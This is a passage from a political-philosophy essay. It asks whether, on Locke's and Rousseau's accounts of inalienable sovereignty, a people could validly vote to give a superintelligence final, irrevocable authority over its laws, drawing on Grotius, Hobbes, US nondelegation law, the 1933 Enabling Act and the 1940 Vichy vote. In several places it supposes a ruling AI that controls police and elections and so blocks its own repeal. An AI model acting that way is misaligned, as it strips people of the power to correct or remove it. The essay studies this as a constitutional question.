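# Locke and Rousseau on inalienable sovereignty: may a people authorize a superintelligence to rule it?

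## The question and the ideas it rests on

Popular sovereignty is the doctrine that a country's political authority comes from its people, and that rulers hold power only because the people gave it to them. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) and the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau (1712–1778) did much to shape this doctrine. They also argued that a people, or the legislature it has chosen, cannot give away certain powers, which are usually called inalienable. Locke and Rousseau were writing about kings and parliaments, but their arguments also bear on a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every task, including governing.

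Suppose a country holds a referendum on giving a superintelligence final authority over all laws. It could replace any law that parliament passes, and no later vote could change the arrangement. The campaign is honest, the count is fair, and four in five voters say yes. Is the grant valid, in the sense that it gives all citizens a duty to obey, including those who voted no and those not yet born?

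The answer might change if the proposal were limited or revocable. In the limited version, the superintelligence would permanently have the final say, but only on certain laws, such as those on weapons and epidemics. In the revocable version, it would have the final say on everything, but the citizens could vote to take that power back. Each version sets up superintelligent rule, in which a superintelligence holds public power and can override what the people or their representatives decide. Proposals of this kind are debated in 2026 under the name "handover", the deliberate transfer of control over humanity's direction to AI.

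Chung and Schiff (2025) have already used social contract theory to assess AI in government. Their paper, *AI and the Social Contract*, compares AI governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and finds deficits in accountability and participation, among other things. The referendum is a harder case in one respect, because its voters did participate and chose to end their participation.

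### What a sovereign people has

*The Very Idea of Popular Sovereignty* (Morris 2000) defines the sovereign as the ultimate source of political power within a realm. An ultimate authority is the highest one, can regulate all the others, and is final, meaning that its decisions cannot be appealed to any other authority within the system. The "last word" in the referendum refers to this finality. An AI that drafted every bill but needed the citizens' approval would be very influential but not sovereign.

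Morris doubts that a people can be sovereign at all, since in every democracy it acts through intermediaries and only occasionally makes law itself. This is a fair point about daily government, but it has less force against the claim the referendum depends on, which is only that a people can decide who governs it.

The idea of popular sovereignty also tends to combine two views that Kaufman distinguishes in *Consensualism, Voluntarism, and Democratic Authority*. Consensualism is the view that political institutions get their authority only from the people's consent. Voluntarism is the view that valid laws can come only from the will of the people or of their elected representatives. The referendum satisfies consensualism on the day of the vote, but no law the superintelligence imposes afterward satisfies voluntarism. Kaufman grants that a people might conceivably consent to absolute sovereignty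 or to an oligarchy. Anyone who objects to giving a superintelligence this power therefore needs an argument beyond the principle that governments require consent.

### Delegation and alienation

A woman who owns a house and is moving abroad can sign a power of attorney that lets her brother rent it out, collect the money and pay for repairs in her name. She can tell him which tenants to refuse, and she can cancel the arrangement. If she sells him the house instead, he may repaint it, leave it empty or pull it down, and she has no right to get it back if she regrets the sale.

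The power of attorney is a case of delegation, which means letting someone else exercise a power while keeping the right to direct them and take the power back. The sale is a case of alienation, which means giving a power away with no right to reclaim it. Rousseau defined "alienate" in much the same way in *The Social Contract* (1762): "To alienate is to give or to sell."

The scope of a grant does not determine whether it is a delegation or an alienation. A power of attorney can cover everything the woman owns and still be a delegation, but if she sells her garden shed, she alienates it. So the limited version of the referendum alienates part of the lawmaking power, and the revocable version delegates all of it.

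It does so on paper, at least, but the woman's right to cancel is worth little if the brother has changed the locks and no court will help her. A superintelligence that ran the police and the electoral roll could leave a people in the same position. For any revocable grant, one must therefore also ask about effective revocability, meaning the people's actual ability to take power back and not merely its legal right to do so.

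### The royal law

Rousseau attacked a theory that Locke's arguments also rule out. Its defenders accepted that power starts with the people, but held that the people had given it away or could do so.

Their classic text is a sentence by Ulpian, a Roman jurist of the early third century, preserved in the *Digest*, the emperor Justinian's compilation of Roman law. Ulpian wrote that what pleases the emperor has the force of law, because by the *lex regia*, or "royal law", the people confer on him all their authority and power. Historians now doubt that the Romans ever passed such a law, but medieval lawyers assumed they had and argued about its effect.

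Koçak-Şimşek (2020), in *Marsilius of Padua*, describes two camps among the Glossators, the scholars who revived the study of Roman law at Bologna. The majority seem to have read the royal law as a *translatio*, an irrevocable transfer that left the people with no claim on the power they had given. One of them, Lothair, concluded that the Romans could no longer make laws because they had given the emperor every right they possessed. Azo, who taught at Bologna around 1200, read it as a *concessio*, in which the emperor received an office and the use of it, but the people kept the substance of the power and could revoke the transfer.

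Ellerman (2005), in *Translatio versus Concessio*, argues that the distinction that matters is between alienating power (*translatio*) and delegating it (*concessio*). Both positions in the medieval dispute rest on consent. Lothair could agree with Azo that the Roman people had consented, and still hold that they had no power left. Modern liberals, in Ellerman's account, instead contrast consent with coercion and suppose that absolute rule must rest on coercion.

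Azo's position gives limited help against the referendum. He was interpreting an old grant whose exact terms nobody could produce, so he could read it generously. The referendum's terms are plain and include the words "for ever". Opposing it therefore requires the stronger claim that a people cannot make such a grant even explicitly.

Merriam's *History of the Theory of Sovereignty since Rousseau* (1900) describes writers who had taken both sides of that claim by the early seventeenth century. The French jurist Jean Bodin, whose treatise on the commonwealth appeared in 1576, held that a people may surrender its supreme power unconditionally and keep no control over it, but that a king can alienate none of his sovereign rights. Merriam calls these statements confused, and it is hard to see why sovereignty should be transferable when the people hold it but not once a king does. Johannes Althusius,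 writing in 1609, took the opposite side. He held that a people that grants power always remains superior to whoever receives it, and that any terms that harm the people's right are void.

### Grotius and Hobbes

The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius took up sovereignty in *The Law of War and Peace* (1625) because only a sovereign can wage a public war, so he had to establish who is sovereign. He set out to refute those who thought that the people are sovereign everywhere. He observed that Jewish and Roman law both let a man bind himself in servitude to a master of his choice, and asked why a whole people may not likewise transfer its sovereign rights completely, "without reserving any portion to themselves".

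Grotius thought that a people might have good reasons to do so. It might be facing destruction or famine. He cites the Campanians of southern Italy, who in desperation surrendered their city, lands and temples to Rome. A people might also think itself unfit for self-government, like the Cappadocians, who refused a popular government when the Romans offered them one. Voters who believed that only a superintelligence could save them from catastrophe would be in much the same position as the Campanians.

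The argument has two premises. The first is that a person can make himself a slave by agreement, and the second is that a people may do with its public liberty whatever a person may do with his own. Locke denies that anyone can place himself under another's absolute power, which counts against the first premise, and Rousseau rejects both.

According to Merriam, Grotius thought sovereignty, like a field, could be owned outright, held for its use, or held for a time. He would have accepted the referendum as first described, and also the limited version, because he allowed sovereignty to be split. But he counted even a temporary ruler as sovereign only if nobody could revoke the ruler's power during the term. Under the revocable version, voters could dismiss the superintelligence at any moment, so it would not be sovereign by his test.

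Thomas Hobbes wrote soon after the English Civil War and feared its return most. His argument depends on authorization, the act by which a people gives someone the right to act for it or over it. Hobbes argues in *Leviathan* (1651) that people without a common power to keep them in awe live in a condition of war, and that their only way out is to confer all their strength on one man or one assembly. They do this by a covenant of each person with every other. Each gives up the right of governing himself to the chosen ruler, on condition that the others do the same, and agrees to count himself the author of whatever that ruler does for the common peace and safety.

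Hobbes concludes from this covenant that the subjects cannot withdraw their grant without the sovereign's permission. Nor can the sovereign forfeit it by misconduct, because the subjects made their promises to one another and he made none. Those who voted against him must accept him too. A subject who complains that the sovereign has injured him is complaining of an act of which he is himself the author, so he "ought not to accuse any man but himselfe".

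Hobbes's theory is stranger than that of Grotius. It uses the language of authors and agents, as a power of attorney does, but the result is as final as a sale. Hobbes could reach this result because, as Merriam explains, he recognised no people before the sovereign existed. There was only a crowd of individuals, which had never held sovereignty that it could lend or keep back.

Hobbes did set some limits on the duty to obey. Kaufman stresses that subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign is strong enough to maintain public order. That exception would probably seldom apply under a superintelligence.

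### What Locke and Rousseau were writing against

Locke's first opponent was Sir Robert Filmer, whose *Patriarcha*, published in 1680 after his death, traced the authority of kings to Adam's authority over his children. On this theory, kings did not receive their authority from their subjects. Locke answered Filmer in the first of his *Two Treatises of Government* and gave his own account of political power in the second. He therefore had to show both that legitimate power begins in consent and that consent cannot produce an absolute monarch.

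Locke argues in the *Second Treatise* (1689) that absolute monarchy "can be no Form of Civil Government at all". He reasons that people enter civil society to have a common judge for their disputes. An absolute prince and his subjects have no such judge, so they are still in the state of nature with respect to each other.

By 1762 Rousseau could take consent as his starting point. In the first book of *The Social Contract*, he names Grotius and Hobbes as his opponents, accuses Grotius of constantly deriving right from fact, and discusses the comparison between a people and a man who enslaves himself. He disagrees with them about what agreement can do, so anyone who would defend the referendum today is closer to Grotius and Hobbes than to Filmer.

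### Whether it is wise and whether it is possible

Much argument about handing power to AI is about whether the results would be good, which is a different question from whether a people has the power to make the grant. Similarly, a house sale is valid if the seller owns the house and void if he doesn't, whether he gets a tenth of its value or twice its value.

Grotius insisted on separating what a people may lawfully do from what would turn out well. He thought it beside the point to object that surrendering its rights might end badly, since every form of government has its dangers. His opponents can accept the distinction and use it against him. If proof that a superintelligence would govern badly does not make the referendum void, then proof that it would govern superbly does not make the referendum valid.

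Richard Price argued this way on behalf of the American colonists in *Observations on the Nature of Civil Liberty* (1776). He wrote that a people can no more surrender its power to make its own laws to an outside jurisdiction than it can surrender its right to judge for itself in religion, and that agreements to do so are not binding.

The two questions sometimes overlap. In *A System of Moral Philosophy* (1755), the Scottish philosopher Francis Hutcheson called a right alienable only if its transfer can take effect and some human interest may require such transfers. Nobody can change his real opinions at another's command, for example, so the right of private judgement fails the first test and is unalienable. The second test, however, makes alienability depend partly on benefit. If a superintelligence governed far better than any parliament, that would weaken an objection based on interest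 but not one based on effect.

Locke also moves between the two. He first argues that people cannot hand over arbitrary power over themselves, because they have none. Shortly afterwards he argues that, even if they had it, nobody could suppose that they meant to give it away, since they would be worse off than with no government. Only the first argument is about what a people is able to do.

### Five arguments

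Locke has three arguments about what a people or its legislature cannot give away, and Rousseau has two. The delegate's limit is Locke's argument that a legislature cannot pass on its power, because the people only delegated that power to it. The giver's limit is his argument that nobody can give another more power than he has over himself. The right to judge is his claim that a people cannot give up deciding whether its rulers have broken their trust by acting against the purpose for which they hold power. The will argument is Rousseau's claim that a people can hand over power but not its will. The representation argument is his claim that nobody may make laws in the people's place, though others may carry them out.

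## Locke: why a legislature cannot pass on its power to make laws

Of the five arguments, the delegate's limit has the narrowest target and is probably the easiest to defend. Locke gives it in section 141 of the *Second Treatise*, as the last of four limits on the legislative, his noun for the person or body that holds the power to make laws. The legislative must not rule arbitrarily, must govern through standing laws, and must not take anyone's property without consent. It also cannot transfer the power of making laws to anyone else. The reasoning for this last limit has four steps:

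1. Only the people can decide who is to make its laws.
2. The legislative has its power from the people's grant, so it has what the grant conveyed and no more.
3. The grant was "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators".
4. The legislative therefore has no power to put lawmaking in other hands.

Locke adds that laws bind a people only if they come from lawmakers it has chosen and authorized. If a parliament hands over its power anyway, nobody has a duty to obey the new lawmaker.

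Suppose the brother who holds the power of attorney signs the management of his sister's house over to a letting agency. The agency gets no authority over the house, because she authorized him only to find tenants, not to choose her agents. The agency may well be a better manager, but only she can appoint it. Common-law judges treated commercial agents in the same way. An essay from the Federalist Society, an American association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, explains that an agent chosen for particular personal qualities could not delegate the task.

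Locke's argument depends mostly on the third step, which is a claim about what the people's grant contained. He has no document showing this. He infers it from what a people does in setting up a government, which is to agree to obey laws made by certain men in certain forms. Thomas Rutherforth, an English writer on natural law whose *Institutes* appeared in 1754, found this reasoning decisive against a ruler who gives away his power under an ordinary grant. But Rutherforth thought the people could also grant a right to transfer the power.

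The American law professors Mortenson and Bagley (2021) report Rutherforth's view in *Delegation at the Founding* but doubt that it is the best reading of Locke. Rutherforth's view still seems right about the argument itself. If voters adopted a constitution that expressly let parliament appoint an AI as lawmaker, parliament would hold the power that Locke thinks it lacks.

### What the people may do

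Locke's rule against passing on the power to make laws binds only the legislature, not the people who delegated that power. In the chapter *Of the Forms of a Commonwealth*, he lets the majority of a newly formed society choose freely where to place it. The majority may keep lawmaking for itself, or give it to a few men and their heirs or successors, or to one man, with or without his heirs. It may also grant the power for life or for a limited time. When the power comes back, the community can dispose of it again "into what hands they please".

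So the limit on delegates does not rule out the referendum described at the start, because the voters who appoint the lawmaker there are the people entitled to do so. Locke's other objections to that referendum concern what power the people themselves have to give.

Locke does not seem to take this freedom away when he calls the legislative "sacred and unalterable in the hands where the Community have once placed it" in section 134. The rest of the sentence denies the force of law to anybody else's edicts, which suggests that he is thinking of rivals to the legislative, not of the community that created it. The phrase poses little difficulty under a constitution that provides for referendums on constitutional change, because there the people have kept the decision for themselves.

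A superintelligence appointed by a people would itself be a delegate and could not pass its power on. This would matter in practice because developers often replace their AI models. A people that votes for one system has not voted for the next one, and a company that could retrain or replace the system at will would be choosing the country's lawmaker. The grant of power would have to specify who may make such changes and how large a change would require a new vote.

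### What happens when the lawmaker is changed

Locke returns to the subject in the last chapter of the *Second Treatise of Government*, on the dissolution of government. He distinguishes a society, which people form by agreeing to act as one body, from the government it sets up. Conquest usually destroys both, but altering the legislative destroys only the government. Locke's reason, in section 212, is that the members of a society are united through their legislative, which declares their common will. When people whom the society never appointed start making laws, nobody is bound to obey them, and the society may set up a new legislative as it thinks best.

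Locke's next examples assume a constitution much like England's, with a hereditary prince, an assembly of nobles and an elected assembly. The prince alters the legislative if he enforces his own will in place of the laws, keeps the assembly from meeting or debating freely, or changes the way of electing it without the people's consent. Section 217 adds that the government also dissolves if the prince or the legislature delivers the people into subjection to a foreign power, because people entered society to remain an independent society "governed by its own laws".

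The rule in section 217 would plainly cover a superintelligence controlled by another state, but it is less clear whether it covers one built at home. Locke's reason for the rule concerns whose laws the people live under, so it would apply to any ruler that someone else imposed on them, foreign or domestic. But he also allows a people to choose a hereditary monarch, and he counts the result as a lawful commonwealth. Section 217 is therefore an argument against a parliament delivering its people to a superintelligence, but not by itself against the people appointing one.

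A ruler or legislature that tries to transfer its power also loses it. Mortenson and Bagley point to section 238, where Locke discusses a king who subjects his kingdom to another ruler. The king loses his power, and the other ruler gains no right to it. By the same reasoning, a parliament that tried to install a ruling AI could not count on resuming lawmaking when the scheme failed, because its power would have returned to the people.

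### The dispute over "transfer"

American lawyers argue about section 141 because of the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not delegate its legislative power. Federal agencies write many binding rules under powers Congress has given them. If Locke condemned all delegation of lawmaking, and the framers of the US Constitution followed him, much of that rulemaking would look unlawful. Eggert (2021) calls Locke's influence on this point a myth that the doctrine's defenders have constructed.

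Mortenson and Bagley argue that Locke condemned only permanent alienation. They say he took the word "transfer" from the language of property and used it to mean alienation, and kept "delegate" for grants that leave the giver in control. They cite a passage in the *First Treatise* where Locke uses both "alien" and "transfer" for a father's giving away his power over his child. They also cite the German jurist Samuel Pufendorf, who wrote that some kinds of authority cannot be transferred but can be delegated for others to exercise.

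Their best evidence comes from the views Locke was arguing against. Bodin held that a people could surrender its power outright, and Francis Bacon, the English lawyer and philosopher, had applied much the same idea to Parliament. Bacon thought that if Parliament passed an act abolishing all future Parliaments and giving the king their authority, the act would be valid.

Wurman, in *Nondelegation at the Founding* (2021), replies that Locke used the terms more loosely than this. Section 135 uses "transfer" for the people's original grant of power to the legislature, which Mortenson and Bagley themselves regard as a delegation. The founders also used the terms loosely. When the House of Representatives debated in 1791 whether to let the president choose post road routes, James Madison objected to "alienating" the House's powers, while two other opponents spoke of delegating them.

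Wurman has two further replies, which are somewhat in tension. He first argues that a ban on alienation alone would do nothing, because no Congress can bind a later one and so none could alienate its power even if it tried. He also argues that handing power to the president is in effect alienation, because the president can veto the law that would take the power back. John Randolph made this complaint in 1803 about a law giving President Jefferson full power to make rules for the Louisiana Territory. Randolph said that the president, with a small minority of either House, could prevent Congress from ever taking that power back.

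Bacon answered the first of these replies. He agreed that Parliament could not restrain its own future acts while it kept its authority, but he thought it could extinguish that authority. He compared this to the way a man can kill another man but cannot keep him alive and stop him breathing. Mortenson and Bagley concede that American lawyers have almost never needed a ban on alienation, since Congress would practically have to abolish itself to break it. A statute giving a superintelligence the final say forever would amount to Congress abolishing itself.

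Mortenson and Bagley seem to be right about whom Locke was attacking, but his reason rules out more than their reading allows. If the people never gave the legislature the power to make legislators, it cannot make one even for a year. Likewise, the brother cannot give the letting agency any authority, even if he means to take the job back in the autumn.

This doesn't forbid all rulemaking by agencies. In section 134 Locke mentions subordinate powers within a country, and holds that all obedience is ultimately owed to the supreme power and the laws it enacts. An official who fills in the details of a statute is still subordinate in this sense, because people obey the statute and the legislature can amend it. Replying to their critics, Mortenson and Bagley (2022) make the related point that in American law the same act of rulemaking can be both legislative and executive, depending on which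 relationship one looks at.

Both readings forbid a legislature to set up permanent superintelligent rule, including the limited version that covers only weapons and epidemics, because a superintelligence that can override the legislature is not subordinate to it. They disagree about a grant that the legislature could revoke by an ordinary vote. Mortenson and Bagley's reading permits it. Wurman would ask whether the recipient could obstruct that vote. A superintelligence with the power to override laws could presumably override the law dismissing it, unless the grant made an exception.

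### The US Supreme Court

The Supreme Court has taken a middle position: Congress may not delegate its legislative power, but it may leave an agency discretion in applying a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle". This means Congress must make clear the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) confirmed this rule. The Court voted six to three to uphold a scheme under which telephone companies pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a federal agency, sets the payments, and a private company prepares the financial estimates. The Court thought it enough that the law required payments "sufficient" for a defined set of services.

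This test is lenient. According to the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case, also titled *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), the Court has struck down federal statutes for delegating legislative power only twice, both in 1935. Howe and Shemtob (2025), in *Justices pass on opportunity to further limit the power of federal agencies*, report that Justice Neil Gorsuch, dissenting, questioned whether the test works and asked the Court to look for others. According to Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, all three main opinions nonetheless tie an agency's permitted discretion to the scope of its power, so that a larger power needs tighter guidance. A statute giving a superintelligence final authority over all laws would combine the largest possible power with no guidance, and it is hard to see how it could pass even the majority's test.

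The Court also held that the FCC had not handed its power to the private company, because the company only made recommendations. The FCC reviewed the company's figures, could revise them and had the final decision. Kagan wrote that a law breaks the rule on private delegation when it allows "non-governmental entities to govern". By this standard, a government may use a company's AI to estimate, draft and advise. But if officials could no longer check or reject the AI's output, the arrangement would lack the government control that made the FCC's lawful, even if officials still formally had the final decision.

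### The Enabling Act of 1933

On 23 March 1933 the Reichstag, the German parliament, passed the Enabling Act by 444 votes to 94. The Act let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, including laws that departed from the constitution. Only Social Democrats voted against it. The 81 Communist deputies were in custody, in hiding or abroad, and 26 Social Democrats were also absent. Nazi stormtroopers stood in the chamber.

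The missing deputies would not have changed the result, because the Act needed a two-thirds majority and the 444 votes in favour were more than two thirds of all 647 seats. Intimidation is a more serious objection. Locke held that men who meet are a legislature only if they also have "freedom of debating", and the Reichstag did not have this freedom when it voted with stormtroopers watching.

Even if the deputies had been free and had voted yes, the delegate's limit would still have applied. The government's defenders could answer that the Reichstag had followed the procedure for amending the constitution, and that a power to amend includes a power to change who makes the laws. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the leading commentary on the Weimar constitution, recognised no limits on what an amendment could contain. Carl Schmitt had argued in 1928 that a power to amend a constitution is not a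 power to replace it, although he welcomed the Act five years later. Locke's argument favours Schmitt's earlier view, because the German people had given the Reichstag a procedure for changing the rules but had not authorised it to choose them another legislator.

As written, the Enabling Act of 1933 only delegated legislative power to the German cabinet. It was to lapse in April 1937, or sooner if another cabinet took office, and the Reichstag kept its own power to pass laws. A ban on permanent alienation would therefore be hard to apply to the Act, but Locke's ban on making legislators clearly rules it out, because the Act let the cabinet make laws. In practice the grant soon became impossible to revoke. In July 1933 the cabinet used its new power to outlaw every party except the Nazi party, and a one-party Reichstag renewed the Act in 1937 and again in 1939.

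As Mortenson and Bagley recount, the English Parliament gave Henry VIII's proclamations the force of statute in 1539. The jurist William Blackstone later thought this measure would have led to despotism, but Parliament still existed in the next reign and repealed it. The grants of power to Henry and to Hitler's cabinet differed less in their wording than in how easily they could be revoked in practice, and a superintelligence would be far better able than Hitler's cabinet to prevent a repeal.

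### The French vote of 10 July 1940

France's parliament went further than the Reichstag and gave away the power to write a constitution. After German forces defeated the country in six weeks, the two chambers met in Vichy. On 9 July they voted that the constitution needed revision, by 395 to 3 in the Chamber of Deputies and 229 to 1 in the Senate. The next day, sitting together as the National Assembly, they voted 569 to 80, with about twenty abstentions, to give the government full powers to issue a new constitution under the authority and signature of Marshal Philippe Pétain.

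On 11 July, before there was a new constitution, Pétain declared himself head of state, took over the lawmaking power and adjourned the chambers until further notice. On 12 July he named Pierre Laval as his successor, thereby choosing who would next hold the lawmaking power that the Assembly had given him.

That December, René Cassin, a law professor who had joined Charles de Gaulle in London, argued in the journal *La France Libre* that the vote was void. The constitutional laws of 1875 had authorized the National Assembly to revise the constitution but not to transfer that power, so the Assembly could not give it to Pétain. This is the same limit Locke placed on a legislature's power to make laws, applied to the power to revise a constitution.

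Pétain's defenders could argue that the Assembly had the power to revise any article, including the one on how to revise. But by that reasoning, any delegate with a power of amendment could remove every limit on itself. They have a stronger argument in the law's requirement that the nation ratify the new constitution, which meant the Assembly had not excluded the people altogether. If Pétain had only drafted a text and put it to a free vote, Locke would have had no objection, because a drafter makes no laws. But Pétain broke Locke's rule by governing through his own decrees in the meantime, and the vote was never held.

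De Gaulle's provisional government adopted Cassin's conclusion in an ordinance of 9 August 1944, which declared that the Republic had never legally ceased to exist. The government could act on this because the Allied armies were driving the Germans out of France. Cassin's argument was just as sound in 1940, but no one could use it then to reconvene parliament.

### Parliaments, presidents and AI companies

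A parliament that installed a ruling AI by statute, without asking the people, would be handing over its power to make laws, which Locke says it cannot do. A constitutional amendment that parliament passed alone would have the same defect, for the reasons that apply to 1933 and 1940. A recent election victory for the governing party would not help much. The Nazis and their allies had won almost 52 per cent of the vote less than three weeks before the Enabling Act. Voters in a general election fill an office whose powers are already fixed, and they do not usually mean to abolish it. If a party had campaigned on the AI and little else, the election would come closer to a referendum, though a referendum would still be the honest way to find out whether the people consented.

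An emergency doesn't enlarge the people's grant of power to the legislature either. During the Revolutionary War, members of Virginia's legislature proposed appointing a dictator. Thomas Jefferson answered, in a passage Mortenson and Bagley quote, that the laws of nature forbid legislators to transfer their powers to others "without consulting the people". A parliament facing an epidemic or a war could let an AI direct the response under a statute that parliament could amend at any time, but it could not replace itself with the AI.

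A president has even less power to transfer than a legislature does. Presidents may delegate much of the work of carrying out the laws, and an AI that processed tax returns or scheduled inspections would raise no difficulty under section 141. But if a president ordered officials to follow the AI's instructions where they conflicted with statute, this would be Locke's case of the prince who enforces his own will in place of the laws, even though the instructions came from a machine.

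If an AI company simply took control, the people would have delegated no lawmaking power for it to misuse. Under section 212, which covers this case more directly, nobody would have a duty to obey laws made by the company or its system, because the people appointed neither to make them. A contract with the government would not change this, because a government cannot transfer its lawmaking power, even by sale.

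Locke's argument is harder to apply if nobody ever decides to hand over power. A parliament might keep meeting and voting but pass every bill an AI drafted, because its members no longer understood the bills or no longer dared to reject them. A court would have no act of transfer to strike down. Locke says that "it is not names that constitute governments", but the use of the powers that go with them, and by that standard such a parliament would no longer be the legislature. But he was thinking of a prince who stops an assembly from doing its work, and this assembly would have stopped by itself. The best evidence that it still made the laws would be that it sometimes refused the AI's advice and that its refusal took effect.

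Asking the people before the AI takes power would cure most of these defects. A vote held afterwards might also cure them, since Locke lets a people whose government has dissolved set up whatever legislature it thinks best. But the voters would need to be free to say no, and they might not be if the superintelligence was already running the election.

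## Locke: what a people itself has no power to give

A referendum satisfies the delegate's limit, because the people choose the new lawmaker themselves. The giver's limit is harder to satisfy, because it applies to the people as well as to parliaments. Locke argues that nobody can grant a ruler absolute arbitrary power, meaning power over life, liberty and property that follows no standing law and answers to no one. A people could not grant it even by a unanimous vote. He builds the argument in sections 6, 22, 23 and 135 of the *Second Treatise*:

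1. Nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, or over another person's life, liberty or possessions.
2. Nobody can give another more power than he has himself.
3. The legislative's power is only the joint power that the members of the society gave up to it.
4. No legislative can therefore have arbitrary power over the people, whoever set it up and however many of them agreed.

If the woman who moved abroad had only been renting her house, she could have taken in a lodger or left her brother in charge. But she could not have sold it, even if she and every other tenant in the street had signed a contract of sale.

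Olsthoorn (2020), in *Self-Ownership and Despotism*, stresses that Locke thinks such a grant is impossible, not merely wrong. Someone who buys a Cézanne on condition that he preserves it never has a right to destroy it, so he cannot pass that right on. If he had bought it outright, destroying it might still be wrong, but he would have the right to do it. The difference matters for the referendum because a wrongful gift can still be valid. A father who gives away money his children need does wrong, but the money now belongs to someone else.

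### Human life as God's property

Locke's reason for the first step is religious. In section 6, he calls human beings the workmanship of an all-powerful Maker and therefore His property, made to last as long as He pleases. A man therefore may not destroy himself, though he may do what he likes with his possessions.

Locke also wrote that every man has a property in his own person, which seems to contradict God's ownership of us. Olsthoorn resolves this by distinguishing the person from the life. God owns our lives, but each of us owns his person, so he is born under nobody's authority and may choose whose authority to accept. He can marry, take a job or join a commonwealth. But he cannot place himself under a ruler who may kill him at will, because that would also dispose of his life, which belongs to God.

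Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a theory of inalienable rights. A. John Simmons, in *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Treatises* (1983), argues that it does not, because an inalienable right is one that its holder has but cannot give away, while Locke describes a right that nobody has. On this reading, people can give away any right they do have. Glenn, in *Inalienable Rights and Locke's Argument for Limited Government*, holds that the ban on suicide does give people inalienable rights, and that Locke's case against slavery and his defence of revolution both depend on it.

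Simmons describes section 23 accurately, but Glenn can point to section 149, where Locke mentions a right of self-preservation that people have no power to part with. The dispute matters less for the referendum than it might seem, because neither reading treats the right to take part in lawmaking as something a people cannot give up, and Locke plainly lets a people give lawmaking to a hereditary monarch.

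The second step, that nobody can give more than he has, is an old maxim of Roman law, but it is hard to reconcile with ordinary government. Courts set up by voters may lock up a burglar, though no voter may do so. Locke replies that in the state of nature everyone has a right to punish wrongdoers, which he admits will seem a strange doctrine. Anyone who rejects it has to accept that a society can hold powers that none of its members had. That would weaken Locke's argument without destroying it, because the need for justice might explain a society's power to punish under law but could not explain a power to kill at pleasure.

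Lecture notes from Pomona College's *Political Philosophy Spring 2018* (2018) interpret "power" in section 23 as permission, so that nobody can permit others to do what he may not do himself. This makes the argument depend even more on God's ownership. A man who invites a stranger to take a bicycle withdraws his own objection, but if the bicycle belongs to his neighbour, the neighbour's objection still stands. In Locke's argument, God is the neighbour. Without God, a man who consents to another's power over his life seems to have removed the only objection to it.

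### Replacing the theology

Part of Locke's argument does not depend on God. In section 135 he denies that anyone has arbitrary power over other people, which requires only the premise that people are equals. Four in five voters have no arbitrary power over the remaining fifth, so they cannot give a superintelligence any. Joining a society does not clearly commit the minority to accept such a decision, since few citizens have ever explicitly agreed to majority rule, and it is implausible that they agreed to this use of it. A secular reader can therefore accept Locke's conclusion for any referendum likely to take place, though a unanimous vote that binds only the voters is harder to rule out.

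Modern libertarians have built on Locke's remark that every man has a property in his own person, but it is a doubtful replacement because owners can usually sell what they own. Olsthoorn thinks this is why Locke's secular followers waver about whether a person may sell himself into slavery. Some define self-ownership so that it excludes such a sale, and their critics call this ad hoc.

Locke himself offers another replacement in section 131, where he says that no rational creature can be supposed to change its condition "with an intention to be worse", and so doubts that a people ever meant to grant arbitrary power. This is a good rule for interpreting a vague grant, but it does not show that a people could not make an explicit one. Voters who expected the superintelligence to save them from catastrophe would not be intending to make themselves worse off.

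### Nozick and Mill on voluntary slavery

The American libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted the conclusion that Locke tried to block, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a free system would allow a man to sell himself into slavery. Ellerman, in *Inalienable Rights*, credits him with accepting what the logic of consent implies for whole communities as well as individuals. If each citizen may sell himself, all of them may do so together.

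Such contracts have existed. According to Ellerman, six American states in the decade before the Civil War had laws that let free Black people choose a master and become slaves. Free Black people had few rights and in some places faced expulsion, so their signatures are poor evidence of free choice. If Nozick replied that his view covers only choices that are really free, he too would have to ask what would happen to voters who refused the superintelligence.

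John Stuart Mill took the opposite view in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that we normally leave people's choices alone because we value their liberty and because a free choice is some evidence that the chooser finds the result at least bearable. Someone who sells himself into slavery gives up all his later choices, and because he cannot leave, his staying is no evidence that he is content. Respect for his freedom is therefore no reason to enforce the sale, and Mill concludes that he cannot be "free not to be free".

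Mill admits that his reasons apply well beyond slavery, but also that they are limited everywhere by the needs of life, which require people to make binding promises. His argument does not establish how much freedom a person can sign away. A citizen under superintelligent rule might still choose her work, her religion and her friends, and lose only her share in making the laws. She would lose much less than a slave does, although the loss would be permanent. Mill's argument is therefore a serious but not conclusive reason against the permanent referendum. It gives little reason against the revocable one, because each year that voters could dismiss the superintelligence and did not would be new evidence that they wanted it.

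### Waiving a right and giving it up

Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, discussed a related distinction between waiving and relinquishing a right in the Tanner Lectures on Human Values. Someone who waives a right keeps it but lets another person do what it would otherwise forbid, while someone who relinquishes a right no longer has it. A patient who consents to an operation waives her right not to be cut open, and she can change her mind on the way to the operating theatre. If she could sign a paper letting the surgeon operate on her whenever he chose for the rest of her life, she would relinquish that right by signing it.

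Feinberg used the distinction between waiving and relinquishing a right to argue that the right to life may be inalienable and voluntary euthanasia still permissible, because a person who asks to die waives the right without losing it. Locke could not agree, since he held that a person's life belongs to God. But Feinberg's version doesn't depend on theology, and it fits lawmaking well. Citizens who adopt an AI's draft law waive their right to write a different one. If they vote that the AI's laws will bind them for ever, they relinquish that right. The distinction explains how relinquishing the right would differ from waiving it, but Mill's argument, or some other, is still needed to show that citizens cannot relinquish it.

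### Whether responsible choice can change hands

A different tradition holds that a person keeps some things even if he signs them away. Hutcheson said this of private judgement, because an attempt to transfer it could not take effect. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel generalized the point in the *Philosophy of Right* (1821), which Ellerman quotes in his *Source-Paper on Inalienability Theory*. Hegel held that a person can give up a thing by withdrawing his will from it only if the thing is external to him, and that he therefore cannot give up being a responsible agent.

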